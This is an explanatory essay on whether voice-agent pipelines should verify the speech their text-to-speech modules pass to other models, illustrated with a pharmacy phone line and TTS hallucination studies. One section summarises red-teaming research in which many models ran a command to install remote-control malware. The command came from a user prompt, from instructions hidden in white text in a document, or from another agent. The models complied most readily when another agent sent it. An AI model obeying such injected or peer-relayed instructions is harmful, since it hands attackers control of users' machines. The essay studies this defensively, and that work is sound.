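# Should AI pipelines check the speech that their own text-to-speech module passes to other models?

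## What does a text-to-speech module hand on, and which models receive it?

A text-to-speech (TTS) module turns written text into audio. Telephone lines, voice assistants, navigation devices and animated characters rely on one. The listener is usually a person, who can ask to hear a garbled word again. In many systems the audio also goes to another program, which may transcribe it, summarise it, animate a face in time with it, train on it or act on it. Whether that program should check the speech first depends on what it receives from the module and what it does next.

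In an invented but ordinary case, a patient calls a pharmacy's telephone line to reorder a medicine. A language model, a program that generates text, writes the reply "Your confirmation code is 100007". The TTS module speaks the sentence, the patient writes the number down, and the line records the call. A second model then extracts the code from the recording and updates the patient's record. Although the pharmacy's own software wrote, spoke and extracted the number, none of these steps guarantees that the number in the patient's record is the one the language model wrote.

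### From the caller's voice to the written reply

The pharmacy line is a cascaded system, with separate modules for recognition, language and speech. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) says that most practical spoken dialogue systems are cascaded because the modules are easy to integrate and to replace one at a time. According to *LTS-VoiceAgent* (2026), the design remains dominant where an application needs strong reasoning and control. But OpenAI's Realtime API, one of two commercial services that the face-animation software in *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) connects to, runs on end-to-end speech models, which take in audio and produce audio with no separate TTS module. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from Salesforce, therefore overstates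 when it says that all production voice agents are cascaded.

The Salesforce tutorial is still a good guide to the cascaded design because it gives the form of the data that each module passes to the next. The caller's speech arrives as audio samples, a list of numbers that trace the sound wave. There are 16,000 samples a second, and they travel in pieces of 20 milliseconds, or 640 bytes. A small detector treats 700 milliseconds of silence as the end of the caller's turn. The automatic speech recognition (ASR) module turns the samples into partial transcripts, which may still change, and then a final one. Qiu and colleagues send only the final transcript to the language model. By contrast, *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) presents an assistant that predicts a search request from the first words of a sentence and launches it while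 the caller is still speaking.

The language model produces its reply in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. If it needs outside information or needs to change something, it returns a structured request for a tool instead of a sentence. The tutorial's example is a hospital receptionist with five tools, including one that looks up a patient and one that cancels an appointment. Ordinary code runs the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the answer to be spoken.

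A sentence buffer sits between the language model and the TTS module. It collects tokens until it reaches a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space, ignores the stops in "Dr." and in decimal numbers, and holds back anything shorter than ten characters. *ChipChat* (2025) describes a faster design, in which the TTS module starts after five words. In both designs, speech can begin before the language model finishes its reply, so a check on the complete reply would come too late for the opening words.

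The TTS module may receive plain text, which does not specify how to say a number. W3C (2002), the standards body for the web, gave the example of "1/2" in an early draft of its Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML): the right reading may be "half", "January second", "February first" or "one of two". The pharmacy's "100007" could likewise be read as "one hundred thousand and seven" or as six separate digits. SSML's say-as element lets the sender mark what kind of thing a piece of text is. Microsoft's documentation shows a setting that makes the synthesiser pronounce each character separately, which is what a confirmation code needs. Without the markup, the TTS module has to infer the reading, so two recordings of the same sentence can sound quite different and both be correct.

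### What leaves the module

The module's main output is again a stream of audio samples. In the system that Qiu and colleagues built, the audio has 24,000 samples per second and is sent in pieces of varying size. Short text messages accompany it to signal events such as the agent starting or stopping speaking. Raw samples don't include the intended words or the name of the module that made them, so a program that receives only the samples has to infer both from the sound or get them another way.

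Some modules also produce timing data. Amazon's speech service, Polly, can return speech marks, which AWS's *Speech marks* defines as metadata on where each word or sentence starts and ends in the audio. A developer can use them to synchronise an animated mouth. In AWS's example, "Mary had a little lamb", the mark for "had" gives a start time of 373 milliseconds and a position from byte 5 to byte 8 of the text. The word in each mark is taken from the input text, so it records what the module was supposed to say at that moment. A program that treats the marks as a transcript of the audio would miss any word that the module got wrong.

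Speech tokens are a further form of data, between text and sound. Each token comes from a fixed inventory and represents a short stretch of speech, which lets a language model process speech much as it processes text. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) divides them into acoustic and semantic tokens. Acoustic tokens come from models that compress audio and rebuild it, and *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) explains that they keep fine detail such as the speaker's identity and the background noise. Semantic tokens are meant to capture the linguistic content. In many current TTS modules the tokens are an internal step on the way to audio, but *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) notes a growing reliance on acoustic tokens as the interface between speech models and language models. The type of token matters for checking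 because a module that receives only semantic tokens has little information about whose voice it was.

Playback is the last step and lags behind the others. The commercial synthesiser in the Salesforce tutorial works ten to twenty times faster than real time, so a twenty-second answer can be fully synthesised in one or two seconds. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) points out that text generation, synthesis and playback run out of step, which leaves it unclear, after an interruption, how much of a voice agent's answer the user heard. When interrupted, the talking-face software of Kravtsov and colleagues discards the speech still in its queue and reports how much of the current reply had already gone through. On the pharmacy line, if a patient says "hang on" after the third digit, the recording may contain only three of the six digits that the language model wrote and the TTS module synthesised.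 The second model then has the wrong number even though no module has failed.

### The programs at the other end

A receiving module is any model or program that takes the TTS module's output as its input. The pharmacy's second model is one of the simplest kind, a speech recogniser followed by a summariser. A call centre that summarises every call in writing would have one too, because its recordings contain the automated agent's voice as well as the customer's.

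A less obvious recipient is an audio language model under test. For its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI converted written test questions to audio with Voice Engine, its own TTS model, and fed the audio to GPT-4o. This let it reuse many existing tests. OpenAI warned that a mistake in the results could come from GPT-4o or from the TTS model failing to render the text, and it avoided or rewrote questions full of equations or code. On a safety measure where higher is better, GPT-4o scored 0.95 with text and 0.93 with audio. Given OpenAI's warning, Voice Engine may have caused some of that small gap.

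Synthetic speech can also serve as training material. In *A Self-Refining Framework for Enhancing ASR Using TTS-Synthesized Data*, Chou, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated about 10,000 hours of Mandarin speech to improve a recogniser. Their TTS system sometimes inserted unrelated words or produced unintelligible sound, and they warn that a recogniser trained on such pairs of speech and text can learn to leave out certain words and phrases. To check the speech, they transcribed it with a smaller recogniser and removed the clips whose transcripts differed too much from the text, which left 4,000 hours. A fault that gets through at this hand-off becomes part of the recogniser and may return whenever somebody uses it.

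Voice converters change the speaker's apparent identity or emotion but not the words. *MASS* (2021) passes a TTS module's speech through one converter for emotion and another for speaker identity. The converter in *Voice Filter* (2022) comes earlier in the pipeline and receives mel-spectrograms, which show how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time. A later module turns the spectrograms into a waveform, so a speech recogniser would have no finished audio to transcribe when the converter receives its input.

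A talking-face generator needs the TTS audio to animate the lips. The software of Kravtsov and colleagues receives each reply as a start marker, pieces of audio and an end marker, and cuts the audio into 200-millisecond windows. For each video frame, it computes 42 numbers that describe the turn of the head and the shape of the brow, eyes and mouth. Its four rules for admitting audio to a window concern only length and order. If the TTS module drops a digit, the face will presumably mouth the shorter number. *ICo3D* (2026) describes a comparable system, a three-dimensional virtual human whose facial expressions follow the TTS audio.

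The audio may also leave the company. Suppose the pharmacy's line calls an insurer and the insurer's voice agent answers. The telephone network carries only sound, so the insurer's system gets no text, markup or timing data, and it cannot look up what the pharmacy's language model wrote.

Finally, the device's own microphone receives TTS audio, though nobody designed it to, because it picks up whatever the loudspeaker plays. To counter this, Qiu and colleagues use the browser's echo cancellation and a gate on the server that turns the microphone signal down while the agent is speaking. Without such measures, the system can treat the agent's words as the caller's, so a smart speaker can obey a command from its own loudspeaker.

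### Right words, right source, right to act

People often confuse three properties when they discuss "trusting" a module's output. Validation establishes that the data is what it should be, in this case that the audio contains the words "one, zero, zero, zero, zero, seven". Authentication establishes that the data came from the claimed sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Authority is what a source is allowed to make the system do.

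Computer security has long separated authentication from authorization. Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, defines authentication as determining the source of a request and authorization as deciding whether to accept it. He adds that finding the source is not simple in a system with many parts, especially when different authorities manage them. The call from the pharmacy to the insurer is such a system. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to speech in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of security in voice agents that run on local devices. They write that knowing who is speaking does not determine what that speaker may control.

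They also define a security failure with a formula. A policy P takes the source of the speech, the intended addressee, the requested operation and the context, and returns 1 to permit the operation or 0 to refuse it. The system has only estimates of the source and addressee, and a security failure occurs when P returns 1 for the estimates but would have returned 0 for the true values. This covers a cloned voice, or a bystander whose remark the system mistakes for the caller's, but not a wrong word, because P receives the same requested operation both times. If the TTS module drops a zero and the second model asks to store 10007, the source and permission are both genuine, so the formula doesn't count this as a failure even though the patient's record is wrong.

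The pharmacy's pipeline can fail in the other ways too. An outsider could splice a cloned voice saying exactly "Your confirmation code is 100007" into the recording, and it would pass a check on the words alone. Or the TTS module might read back, for confirmation, a patient's message that includes the sentence "cancel my other prescriptions". The audio would then match its text and come from the pharmacy's module, but neither fact would give the second model permission to cancel anything.

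### Where a check could sit on the pharmacy line

| Hand-off | What passes | A check that could sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Caller to recogniser | Audio samples | Is this the caller, or the line's own voice coming back? |
| Recogniser to language model | Transcript | Is the transcript final, and does it make sense as a request? |
| Language model to TTS module | Text or markup | Does the code match the pharmacy's database, and is it marked for reading digit by digit? |
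| TTS module to telephone line | Audio samples, perhaps timing data | Does the audio contain the six digits in order? |
| Recording to second model | Stored audio | Did this recording come unaltered from the pharmacy's line, and do its digits match the text? |
| Second model to patient's record | Structured request | May this model change this field, on the strength of these words? |

The pipeline deliberately passes on the TTS module's speech at two of these hand-offs, first to the telephone line and again as part of the recording. Checking the audio before it reaches the line protects both the patient and the record, but makes the patient wait. A check when the second model opens the recording can run slowly without keeping anyone waiting, but somebody has to pass along the original text for comparison. By then the patient may already have written down the wrong number and hung up.

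## Why do modules inside one system accept each other's output unchecked?

The pharmacy's second model normally updates the patient's record without checking whether the TTS module spoke the right number. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of security in systems built around language models, calls this trust inheritance, meaning that a later component accepts an earlier one's output without checking it. Habit is probably part of the reason, but there is also a serious engineering case for not checking output passed between internal modules.

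### One owner and one network

Suppose one company owns the language model, the TTS module and the second model, and runs all three on machines that outsiders can't reach. The same team chooses the version of each and tests them together before launch. An intruder who could swap the audio between two modules could probably also alter the program that opens it, or write to the patient's record directly, so checking the audio at the hand-off would do little to stop them. The check would still cost money and would delay a live call. The caller, however, could be anyone. Developers therefore tend to draw the trust boundary, the line across which a system checks data before using it, around the whole system.

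The checks that do exist inside the system mostly cover the form of the audio, like the talking-face software's four rules about its length and order. Programs need such rules to run. If the sample rate is wrong, the voice comes out too fast or too slow and somebody notices the same day. But if the voice reads out a wrong digit, every program keeps running normally, so nobody is prompted to add a test for it.

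### Design by contract

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, gave the best-known argument against checking the same thing twice. He opposed defensive programming, the advice that every routine should test its inputs even if the caller already has. He argued that each extra test adds software that can itself go wrong, and so seems to need further tests.

Meyer's alternative gives each routine a contract. A precondition states what the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition states what the routine guarantees in return. His example is a routine that adds a child to a node in a data tree. The precondition is that the new child exists. The postcondition is that the current node is now the child's parent and has one more child than before. A condition may appear in the precondition or in a test inside the routine, but never in both. If the caller breaks the precondition, the routine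 is not bound by the postcondition, just as a courier is not obliged to deliver a parcel that is over the weight limit.

On the pharmacy line, the second model's precondition would be that the recording contains the digits the language model wrote. The upstream modules would have to guarantee this, so the second model would have no reason to test it again. But Meyer called redundant checks unnecessary only if the contract is "precise and explicit", and he conceded that without stated contracts, defensive programming may be the only reasonable approach. The TTS module's contract specifies the sample rate and number format exactly, but it usually doesn't cover the words. A module that sometimes drops a digit couldn't guarantee to speak every word.

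Meyer himself raised a further difficulty with contracts when several processes run at once. A caller checks that a queue has room, another process fills the last place, and the insertion fails even though the caller met the contract. Checking the recording has the same weakness. The audio can pass a check with all six digits in it, but if the patient then cuts the playback short, the second model relies on a guarantee that no longer holds.

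Meyer also let developers choose which conditions the software would test while running. By default, it tested only preconditions, partly because new programs often call mature libraries, and bugs in those programs show up as bad inputs to the libraries. By the same logic, a team that has just replaced its TTS module has good reason to turn on checks in the modules that receive the audio, and could relax them once the new module has a record of working reliably.

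### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that a connection cannot completely provide a function, such as a check, that depends on knowledge only the programs at its two ends have. A partial check within the connection may improve performance, but it can't replace the check at the end.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from computer A to computer B as its main example. The disk at A may return wrong data, software on either machine may miscopy a block, a processor may make a brief error, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash halfway. Perfect packet checks in the network would remove only the network's faults. To be sure the copy is correct, the program at B has to read the file back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the whole file)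 and send it to A for comparison. With this check in place, checks inside the network affect only how often the programs have to repeat the transfer.

Saltzer and colleagues had seen data corrupted on an M.I.T. network that lacked the final comparison. The network checked each packet as it travelled from one gateway computer to the next, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

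The end-to-end argument seems to favour leaving the TTS module's output unchecked. A check on the audio as it leaves the module cannot catch errors introduced later, during playback, storage, recognition or the extraction of the number. If somebody has to verify the number at the end anyway, the earlier check looks redundant. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (1984) argues that in a live telephone conversation, the network should pass on slightly damaged sound rather than delay it for correction, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. A patient who hears a garbled digit can also ask to hear it again.

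The paper's next example, a system that stores a spoken message for later, leads to the opposite conclusion. The recipient can no longer ask for a repetition, so accuracy matters more, and a short delay in storing the message does little harm. A call to the pharmacy is a conversation for the patient but also a stored message for the second model. If the modules skip checks because the call is a live conversation, the second model, or the code around it, has to check the recording itself.

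If the receiving model acts on what it hears, the end is even further along. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. Applications found little use for this because they needed to know whether the other computer had acted on the message. On the pharmacy line, what matters is the number stored in the patient's record. An ordinary program can compare that number with the code in the pharmacy's database without processing any audio, and this would catch a dropped zero whichever module dropped it. The patient's handwritten copy is another end of the same system, but no program can inspect it, so the line would have to ask the patient to read the number back. The insurer's voice agent has no original to compare with.

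A file transfer is also easier to redo than some of the actions a model takes. The program at A marks the transfer complete only after the checksums agree, and it can start again if they differ. A wrong number in a record can be overwritten, but a payment or a cancelled prescription may be hard to reverse. The final check on such actions has to happen before the model acts, and so closer to the speech.

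Earlier checks can also save repeated work. If a network loses one message in a hundred, and the losses are independent, a file of 100 messages has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of arriving complete. For 500 messages the chance is below 1 per cent, so a program that checked only the whole file would spend most of its time resending it. The same arithmetic would apply to a long audio guide if the TTS module spoiled, for example, one sentence in a hundred. Checking each sentence as it comes out would let the system redo one sentence instead of the whole guide.

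### Speech has no checksum for its words

A file transfer is easy to check because the copy must match the original bit for bit. Speech can't be checked against its text this way, since two correct recordings of the same sentence may have almost no samples in common. A checksum can show that an audio file hasn't changed since it left the TTS module, but it can't show whether the module dropped a digit from a number.

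To check the words in generated speech, a program has to estimate them from the sound, usually with a speech recogniser. The recogniser takes computing time and makes mistakes, so when its transcript differs from the original text, either the recogniser or the text-to-speech module may be at fault. A developer can test a date or a bank account number with a line or two of code, but no comparable test exists for speech. The lack of a simple test probably explains more of the missing checks than any theory of trust does.

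### The case for checking inside the system

Nine years before the end-to-end paper, Saltzer had co-written a much stricter rule. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for secure design, including complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. To do this, the system needs a dependable way to identify the source of every request. Under this rule, designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check are suspect, because the permission may have changed since.

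Complete mediation addresses only part of the pharmacy's problem. It requires a check when the second model tries to change the patient's record, regardless of what the model heard or who owns the model, but it doesn't require a test of whether the audio contains the right digits. The first principle on the same list is to keep the design as small and simple as possible, which counts against adding checks everywhere. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that complete mediation had "failed to thrive", while least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job needs, had become a staple.

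Zero trust revives the stricter rule for modern networks. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207, 2020), from the American standards institute NIST, rejects the idea that a machine deserves trust merely because of its network location or owner. This directly counters the argument that modules can trust each other because they share an owner and a network. But zero trust governs access to systems and data, so a company could adopt it fully without ever checking the speech it generates.

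Internal hand-offs can also fail badly without an intruder. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, according to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996). The active unit for measuring the rocket's position and motion had failed and sent a diagnostic pattern instead of measurements. The onboard computer read the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. Rejecting the pattern might not have saved the flight, because the backup unit had also failed.

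Receivers that cope too well with faulty input cause a slower kind of harm, which *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023, RFC 9413) describes for internet protocols. When receivers quietly accept malformed messages, the senders' developers don't learn of the fault, other programs come to depend on it, and it becomes hard to remove. A speech recogniser is tolerant by design, because it has to find the most likely words in noisy, accented or clipped speech. This helps it understand callers, but it may also turn a slurred "seven" from the pharmacy's own TTS module into a clean 7, so that the team reading the transcripts doesn't find out what patients have been hearing.

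The contract argument also assumes that the developers of the sender and receiver know about each other. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. A model's predictions may go into a log, where another team finds them and builds on them. Changing the model can then damage systems its developers don't know about.

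An archive of recorded calls makes it easy to feed TTS output to a model it wasn't designed for. A pharmacy may have bought its TTS module to speak to patients and tuned it for a pleasant voice. A year later, another team runs a summariser on the recordings. That team has no guarantee that the speech renders digits correctly and will get no warning when the voice changes.

### What tests on text-only language models add

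Schwarz studied how unchecked assumptions travel through systems built around a language model, and describes 41 recurring patterns of risk. In many of them, the model infers an intention from harmless-looking input and a later stage treats that inference as authorised. He also points to a common assumption, in systems that handle several kinds of input, that text from a specialised module, such as one that reads words in images, is neutral and can go to the language model like any other prompt.

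Schwarz ran the tests behind most of the patterns from 20 August to 10 September 2025 on four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek chat model and Phi-3-mini, a small model run locally. He used the providers' default settings and a fresh session for each trial. All interactions were in text and he executed none of the output, so the tests do not show what a connected system would have done.

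He proposes that a system treat decoded or converted content as untrusted until reclassified, label each piece of content with its origin and permissions, and run a check before content becomes a plan, a tool call or a stored memory. Speech turned back into text would count as converted content. Countermind, his design combining these measures, had not yet been evaluated, so there is no evidence of how much it would prevent or how often it would block legitimate work.

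In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested trust between agents more directly. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, in this case a computer's command line. They tried to make 18 models install a program that would give an attacker remote control of the machine. The instruction came in the user's prompt, in a document that the agent looked up, or in a request from another agent. The document hid the instruction in tiny white letters on a white background. In the third set-up, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which ran it.

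The experimenters then repeated the attacks on three of the models with two narrower tools. One wrapped "ping", which tests a network connection, and the other wrapped "find", which searches for files but can also run other commands.

| Source of the malicious instruction | Full command line | "Ping" tool only | "Find" tool only |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 17 of 18 models ran it | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
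| Poisoned document | 15 of 18 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Llama 4 refused to run the command when it came in either the prompt or the document, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused when it came in the document. All three ran it when another agent sent it. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate trust, however, because the receiving agent's role changed along with the sender. Its job was to execute whatever the calling agent sent, so obedience to that job description could explain much of the result. The threshold for counting a model as vulnerable was also low, since one successful attempt was enough, out of six prompts with up to three runs each. But the attack through another agent also did better when comparing only the most effective prompt for each attack,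 with a success rate of 1.0 against 0.778 for the document attack. All 18 models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for current models.

The "ping" result may be the most useful for a voice system. The second agent extracted the network address it needed from the message and ignored the rest, including the malicious command. It was no better defended against its peer than before, but its narrow job gave it no way to carry out the command. Similarly, if the pharmacy's second model can only write a confirmation code, it has no tool for acting on a sentence in the recording about cancelling prescriptions. The "find" result, however, shows how easily a tool can be broader than it looks.

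Neither experiment used speech. Their results apply best to a language model that reads a transcript of the TTS module's audio, because the speech has been turned back into text. However, the malware in the second experiment was a long string of encoded characters, which probably wouldn't survive being spoken and transcribed, though a short instruction in plain words might. The two studies are little help with voice converters or talking-face generators, which don't follow instructions in words. They also don't cover accidental errors, such as a dropped zero, which can happen without an attacker or a model that obeys instructions it shouldn't.

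Research on text agents gives another reason not to rely on filters at the system's edge. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the layer of the system that each attack or defence concerns. One person did the sorting, so the counts are approximate. The survey also argues formally that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The argument fits the pharmacy, where a filter on the caller's words runs before the TTS module speaks and so can't catch the module's mistakes.

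AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* lists common mistakes in systems where a language model fills in the details of a tool request. One is to validate only what users provide, on the assumption that a model can't generate malformed output. AWS rates the risk of leaving out such validation as high. It recommends several layers of checks, starting with a schema (a formal description of the values each field may contain) and adding business rules that a separate gateway enforces before the request reaches the tool.

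The guidance concerns tool requests and doesn't mention speech, but the pharmacy could apply it where the second model asks to update the record. With almost no extra work, a schema that requires exactly six digits would reject 10007, the code with the dropped zero, but it would still accept 100001, which has a wrong digit but the right length.

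## How often does the speech differ from the text it was made from?

How well a six-digit schema protects the pharmacy depends on how often, and how, a TTS module departs from its text when nobody is attacking it. When the module repeats, skips or invents words, researchers call the result a speech hallucination. On ordinary sentences, the better systems seem to do this in a few clips out of a hundred. Codes, prices and abbreviations are harder. In one developer's test of such expressions, even the best system misread about a third.

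### Why the speech drifts from the text

Many current TTS modules generate speech tokens one at a time, much as language models generate text. Each choice depends on the text, a sample of the voice to imitate and the tokens generated so far. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech*, several tokens often have similar probabilities because slightly different sounds would all be plausible. Most of these modules choose among them partly at random, so the same sentence can come out right on one call and wrong on the next. A token that sounds natural but doesn't fit the text then influences every later choice, and the speech stays fluent but departs from the text.

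To see where this begins, Liu and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without the text. For each token that the model chose, they calculated

G = log p(token | text, voice sample, earlier tokens) − log p(token | voice sample, earlier tokens)

If the text raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, G is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. A value near zero means the model would have been about as likely to choose the token without any text. G was lower around the first error in a faulty clip than at comparable points in correct speech. It was slightly higher across the whole faulty stretch, which suggests that the text was influencing the model again but could no longer bring the speech back to the right place.

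Liu and colleagues then changed the selection rule to favour tokens that the text makes more likely. This cut error rates by up to 55.6 per cent in tests on four models, without retraining. The improvement supports their explanation more strongly than the low values of G alone, though it doesn't show that all hallucinations start this way.

Holding back clips when the text-to-speech model is uncertain would catch only some of its errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes some errors that the model made while uncertain, such as skipping characters in a complicated repetition, and others during which its uncertainty fell.

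The pharmacy's code has four zeros in a row, and repetition may be a source of errors. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) gave TTS models sentences such as "The dog was very big", with "very" repeated up to 32 times. They compared each one with a sentence of the same length in which words such as "quite", "really" and "truly" replaced the repeats. With six or more words in that position, six models from three families got the count exactly right in 94.3 per cent of the varied sentences but only 18.2 per cent of the repetitive ones. The models left copies out more often than they added them, and putting a comma, a full stop or "and" between the copies didn't help.

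However, Borodin and colleagues found no clear difference below six repeats, so their result does not by itself explain a lost zero in 100007. It is stronger evidence of a risk with longer runs, such as the zeros in some account numbers. F5-TTS, which generates an utterance in parallel rather than token by token, also had the weakness, with a gap of 60 percentage points between the two kinds of sentence. VITS, an older parallel design that predicts a separate duration for each unit of text, had no such gap, but it got only about 60 per cent of each kind right.

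### Hallucination rates in four voice-cloning systems

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) measured hallucinations in four openly available systems that imitate a voice from a short recording: Qwen3-TTS, Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS. They used an hour of English speech from each of four collections: LibriSpeech (clean read speech), AMI (meetings), IEMOCAP (acted emotional dialogue) and ATCO2 (noisy air-traffic-control radio). In the main tests, the voice came from one recording and the text from another, as in normal use.

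Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice in two ways. With in-context learning (ICL), the model receives a sample recording and its transcript, then continues in the same voice with the new text. With X-Vector, it receives only a numerical summary of the voice. Baroudi and colleagues flagged 4.1 per cent of the ICL clips and 2.5 per cent of the X-Vector clips as hallucinated. They flagged 18.5 per cent of the XTTS-v2 clips, and almost all of the flagged clips came from the two collections of short utterances, IEMOCAP and ATCO2.

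The clips were flagged by a rough rule for detecting those that run too long. When two of the authors checked 100 flagged clips, only 54 contained a hallucination, so they conclude that the flagged rates overstate the true ones. That is probably right for XTTS-v2, but it may not be for ICL, which has few flags. They also found hallucinations in 3 of 100 unflagged clips, and nearly all of ICL's clips are unflagged. If the same proportions held for ICL, its true rate would be 0.041 × 0.54 + 0.959 × 0.03, or about 5 per cent, slightly above its flagged rate. The same calculation for XTTS-v2 gives about 12 per cent. Three clips are too few to support a precise correction, and the check mixed systems and collections, so the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure for Qwen3-TTS than "a few per cent".

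A rule that flags overlong clips is also poorly suited to catching the pharmacy's fault, because a dropped digit makes a clip shorter. The pharmacy can't assume that its own calls would produce similar rates either. In Baroudi and colleagues' overall quality scores, the type of speech accounted for 63 per cent of the variation and the choice of system for only 15 per cent. They recommend a short test on the kind of material the system will speak, which they consider more useful than switching models.

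### How one wrong word upstream spoils a new sentence

ICL depends on the transcript of the sample recording, and in an automated pipeline a speech recogniser would probably write it. Baroudi and colleagues tested the effect of a transcript error by replacing one word in the middle of the transcript with an unrelated word, leaving the recording unchanged. Across the four collections, the share of flagged clips rose from 1.1 to 14.4 per cent. When they made only a slight change to the word, the share rose to 9.0 per cent. The initial 1.1 per cent is well below the 4.1 per cent they report for ICL elsewhere, and they don't explain the difference, so the size of the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

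One wrong word led to flags much more often when the transcript was short. With three-word transcripts, it led to flags on 65 per cent of the clips, but above eight words the rate fell below 20 per cent. On IEMOCAP, where transcripts averaged about 11 words, the rate rose from 0.8 to 21.2 per cent. It stayed below 1.5 per cent on LibriSpeech and AMI, where transcripts averaged 34 and 84 words. In a long transcript, the correct words apparently outweigh the wrong one.

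The experiment shows an error growing as it passes from one module to the next. The wrong word was in the transcript of the sample recording, not in the text that Qwen3-TTS had to speak. In a real pipeline, it might be a single speech-recognition error in a transcript that no customer sees. Yet the TTS module could turn it into repeated or invented speech in a new sentence whose text was correct. The unrelated word was audible in 7.0 per cent of the clips. In 57 per cent of those clips, it was the first word, as if the model were continuing the sample before starting the new text.

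On the pharmacy line, comparing the TTS module's input with the language model's reply would not reveal this fault, because the two would match. A company usually gives its line one voice, so a mistake in the sample's transcript could raise the risk of this fault in every sentence of every call until somebody corrected it. However, the transcript for a fixed voice needs careful proofreading only once. Baroudi and colleagues advise using ICL when the recording is clean and its verified transcript is longer than ten words, and X-Vector when the recording is short, noisy or untranscribed. A service that clones a new voice for every caller can't easily have a person check each transcript, so X-Vector is the safer choice there.

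### Codes, names and numbers

Developers usually measure how well speech matches its text with word error rate (WER). A recogniser transcribes the speech, and WER is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the original text. "Your confirmation code is one zero zero zero zero seven" has ten words, so a missing zero gives a WER of 10 per cent. In a 200-word call, the same missing zero gives 0.5 per cent, which looks excellent even though the call failed to convey the right code.

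Tee, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *SP-MCQA* that the average can be misleading. They had 40 people with strong English listen to news passages full of names and figures and answer multiple-choice questions about them.

| Speech | Word error rate | Correct answers from listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 9.0% | 90.4% |
| MaskGCT | 7.4% | 89.3% |
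| F5-TTS | 11.3% | 87.1% |
| FishSpeech | 5.7% | 81.2% |

FishSpeech had the lowest WER but the worst result with listeners. It sometimes dropped words in mid-sentence, and one listener noted that it said "2" where the text had 2,000. The WER figures need some caution because Tee and colleagues cut the original recordings imprecisely, which probably explains why real speech scored worse than two of the synthetic voices. But FishSpeech scored almost eleven points below the original recordings on the listeners' answers, which don't depend on a recogniser.

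The closest published test to the pharmacy line is *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated customers call voice agents about flights, healthcare staff matters and IT support. The conversations contain many confirmation codes, names and reference numbers. An audio language model compared each of the agents' spoken turns with the text it was made from. Across the seven cascaded systems, between 91.3 and 98.9 per cent of turns were correct on average, or roughly one faulty turn in 11 for the worst and one in 90 for the best. These rates are approximate because the model's judgements matched those of human linguists about as well as the linguists' judgements matched each other, which was far from perfectly.

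The worst of the seven systems and another that got 98.3 per cent of its turns right both used a TTS module called Voxtral, but with different recognisers and language models. The judge compared the speech with the text that Voxtral received, so the recognisers' mistakes shouldn't affect the scores. The two language models may have written codes and dates in different forms, some of which Voxtral read more accurately than others. If so, a team could lower its error rate by changing the form of the text instead of replacing the TTS module.

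Most of the faults that Bogavelli and colleagues found were in names, codes and other details that a caller can't guess from context. A module called Kokoro left the K out of flight SK915 in three consecutive turns. Sonic 3 read the airport code LAX as "LEX", and Voxtral added a 3 to the end of a request number. A length check would catch the missing K and the extra 3, but it would miss "LEX" because that has the right number of letters.

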